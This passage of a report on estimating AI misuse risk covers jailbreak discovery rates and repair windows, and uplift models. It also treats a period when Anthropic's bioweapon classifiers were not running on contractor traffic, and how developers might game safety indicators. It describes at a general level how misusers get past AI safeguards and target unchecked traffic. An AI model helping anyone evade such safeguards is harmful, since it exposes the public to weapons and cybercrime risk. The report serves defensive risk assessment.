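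The choice can decide whether a risk estimate crosses its threshold. For example, suppose the loss reduces the misuser's speed while a jailbreak is open. A 2% loss lowers the chance of success for the unfixed jailbreak in the table from 8% to 7.9%. A 40% loss lowers it to 5.6%, and even attempts that begin after the jailbreak opens have at most a 7.2% chance. A developer with an 8% threshold could then claim that it never needed to fix the jailbreak.

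Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on the tax unless someone has tested the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task. All four researchers work for Anthropic, and their conclusion goes against its interest, because a large tax would make it easier to argue that its models are safe. They tested only one company's models and used multiple-choice questions instead of real weapons work. Still, it is safer to assume there is no tax, particularly since the tax shrank as the models improved.

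### The limits of the uplift model

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. Its most important limit is that it can't be used to justify a response time when the harm is one-off, because a jailbreak then raises the risk to its new level almost immediately. The researchers leave this problem open.

The method also works best when there are few routes to the harm, because experts have to write requests that represent what misusers would ask. This is much harder for cybercrime in general than for one way of making a particular weapon. The researchers suggest testing requests for an especially easy or harmless-looking form of the crime. If red-teamers can't get help with that, they probably can't get help with harder forms.

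The safety case also has to show that the AI system gives dangerous help only to novices following one route. That claim becomes harder to defend as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a separate category for better-resourced groups making new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rates that risk as low but with substantial uncertainty, compared with "very low but not negligible" for known weapons. Skilled groups can find their own jailbreaks, so measurements of how hard it is for novices to evade safeguards don't apply to them.

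### How other estimates treat safeguards

Many risk estimates leave out changes in safeguard strength or include them only as a qualitative judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cybercrime built for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one model, and language models simulating experts did this for the other eight. The calculations combined thousands of possible values for each input, so the results are ranges.

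However, Murray and colleagues held safeguard strength constant at zero, assuming that attackers can use all of an AI system's relevant abilities. They did this because recent reports suggested that determined people could get past the safeguards of even the leading models. This was a reasonable worst case in 2025, but it is probably too pessimistic for novices using the best-protected models of 2026, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in two of them.

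The researchers suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This would be easy to add, but a single number wouldn't suit all nine models. In the arrival-and-repair example, the chance of getting a single answer is 96%, and the chance of two unbroken weeks of access is 33%. Something like the first figure would suit a scam that requires one good email, and something like the second would suit a long break-in. The factor would also have to change whenever the discovery rate or the exposure window changed.

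A more flexible method comes from software security. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) estimates the daily chance that attackers will exploit flaws in an organisation's computers. It treats the strength of the organisation's defences as a range of possible values, and can reduce the estimated danger from each flaw as it ages. Experts provide the starting values, which are gradually replaced by the organisation's own experience.

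The same approach could work for jailbreaks. Suppose experts expect 0.5 new universal jailbreaks a month, and the modeller gives their opinion as much weight as four months of data. This is equivalent to having seen two jailbreaks in four months. If three more appear in the next two months, the new estimate is five in six months, or 0.83 a month. With a one-week exposure window, the share of time with at least one jailbreak open rises from 12% to 19%, and the chance of success in the six-month illustration rises from 4.9% to 5.5%. The modeller should carry the full range of plausible rates through the calculation, because five jailbreaks are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

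Anthropic's *Risk Report* is closer to a developer's real decisions, but it gives its overall ratings in words. A reader couldn't tell from a rating such as "very low" whether a particular jailbreak had doubled the risk. The report does treat safeguards as changeable. Anthropic searches for widely available universal jailbreaks, fixes those it finds and lists rapid response among its protections. It expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

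The report also distinguishes between the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other companies' systems and the total risk if every developer behaved like Anthropic. Choosing between them changes the comparison in the uplift model. If a rival's equally capable model is easy to jailbreak, the misuser in the illustration has a chance of about 12% whatever Anthropic does, so Anthropic's system adds almost no risk, even without safeguards. The estimate of added risk would jump when the rival fixed its model, although Anthropic hadn't changed anything. A developer could use this argument to excuse weak safeguards, and if every developer did so, the total risk would stay high.

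### When the safeguards aren't running

Every estimate so far assumes the safeguards are switched on. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

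These were contractors rather than the general public, and the model's refusal training is a separate layer, so the gap isn't evidence that anyone got serious help. But the gap lasted eleven months and was still open when the February report came out. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, the company retrospectively raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the problem.

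No amount of red-teaming on the public product would have found this gap. If a share c of users are outside a safeguard's reach, then:

average chance of success = (1 − c) × chance with the safeguard + c × chance without it

With the figures from the illustration, leaving 5% of misusers unchecked would raise the average from 4% to 4.4%. The increase would be much larger if people who wanted to misuse the model knew where they would not be checked. A developer should therefore measure what share of its traffic each safeguard checks, as well as how well the safeguard works on that traffic.

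### Keeping an estimate current

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It can become wrong when the evidence goes out of date. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the work with Clymer, recommends a continuous signal of risk after release, for example from a bug bounty, and describes the safety case as an ongoing process.

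Denney and Pai (2024) addressed the same problem in aviation in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, using the example of an aircraft that taxis without a pilot. They chose indicators measurable during operation, connected each to the part of the safety case that depends on it, and used the measurements to revise the estimated risk. They also outlined a formal way to check whether the indicators and the safety case are consistent.

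For a misuse estimate, the inputs to the model suggest which indicators to monitor:

| Indicator | What it updates | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team hours per answered request | Evasion cost | The developer and outside testers |
| New universal jailbreaks per month | Discovery rate | Anyone, for public ones; private ones are mostly invisible |
| Days from discovery to a fix that survives retesting | Exposure window | The developer, and finders who retest their own jailbreaks |
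| Share of traffic that the safeguards check | How many people face the safeguards at all | The developer |
| Accuracy of the model while jailbroken | Speed of progress during an opening | The developer and outside researchers |

An indicator becomes useful when the developer has decided in advance how to respond when it reaches a certain value. In the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, the developer must act when it forecasts that the risk will exceed the threshold within a month. Waiting until the risk had crossed the threshold would leave no time for a fix.

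The developer controls most of this information. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that rapid development makes it hard to test safeguards realistically and to collect systematic data on how well they work. Outside review can help if the reviewers see enough of the information. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, received non-public material for its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR found that the section didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The section isn't about jailbreaks, but the review shows that independent readers who examine the argument behind a company's risk rating can reach a different view of the rating.

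### Gamed triggers and false alarms

A company has a reason to keep an indicator below a threshold if reaching it means restricting a profitable product. Clymer and colleagues discuss this problem for red-teamers. Employees who own shares in the developer may not try hard to find a jailbreak that would delay a release, and anyone can get bored after months without success. They recommend hiring people who own no shares, paying them for each success and replacing those who do much worse than the rest. They also recommend keeping the test requests secret from the staff who build the safeguards, so that nobody can train the system to pass.

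Those rules make it harder to manipulate the tests, but a company can still influence other indicators. It can keep its count of jailbreaks low by making them hard to report, or shorten its average repair time by calling a jailbreak fixed before anyone has retested it. It can also understate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe severity, and it proposed its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale partly to help companies and governments discuss the risk in consistent terms. A shared scale would make unusually low grades easier to spot, provided someone outside the company could see the jailbreaks.

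An estimate can also be too cautious. If, to be safe, a modeller doubles the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, the result is eight times too high. The developer would then have to restrict its product when the true risk was only an eighth of the threshold. Clymer and colleagues warn that such estimates could end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. After a few false alarms, managers would probably raise the threshold or stop taking the estimate seriously. It would be better to use realistic values with ranges and add one visible safety margin at the end.

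Chance can also cause false alarms. Suppose a developer investigates whenever at least two new universal jailbreaks appear in the same month. If the true rate stays at 0.5 a month, this happens by chance in about 9% of months, which gives a 68% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the rate then doubles to one a month, an investigation starts in only 26% of months. The developer would wait almost four months on average for one to start, longer than the three months the risk took to cross the threshold in the simulation.

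The number of jailbreaks found is therefore a poor trigger for action on its own. A developer could instead respond to every confirmed universal jailbreak, starting with simple measures such as closer monitoring and account bans, and restrict access if the jailbreak is still unpatched after a set number of days. The count would still help improve the estimate of the discovery rate over a year or more, but urgent decisions would depend on how long a known jailbreak had been unpatched and how much harm someone could do with it in that time.
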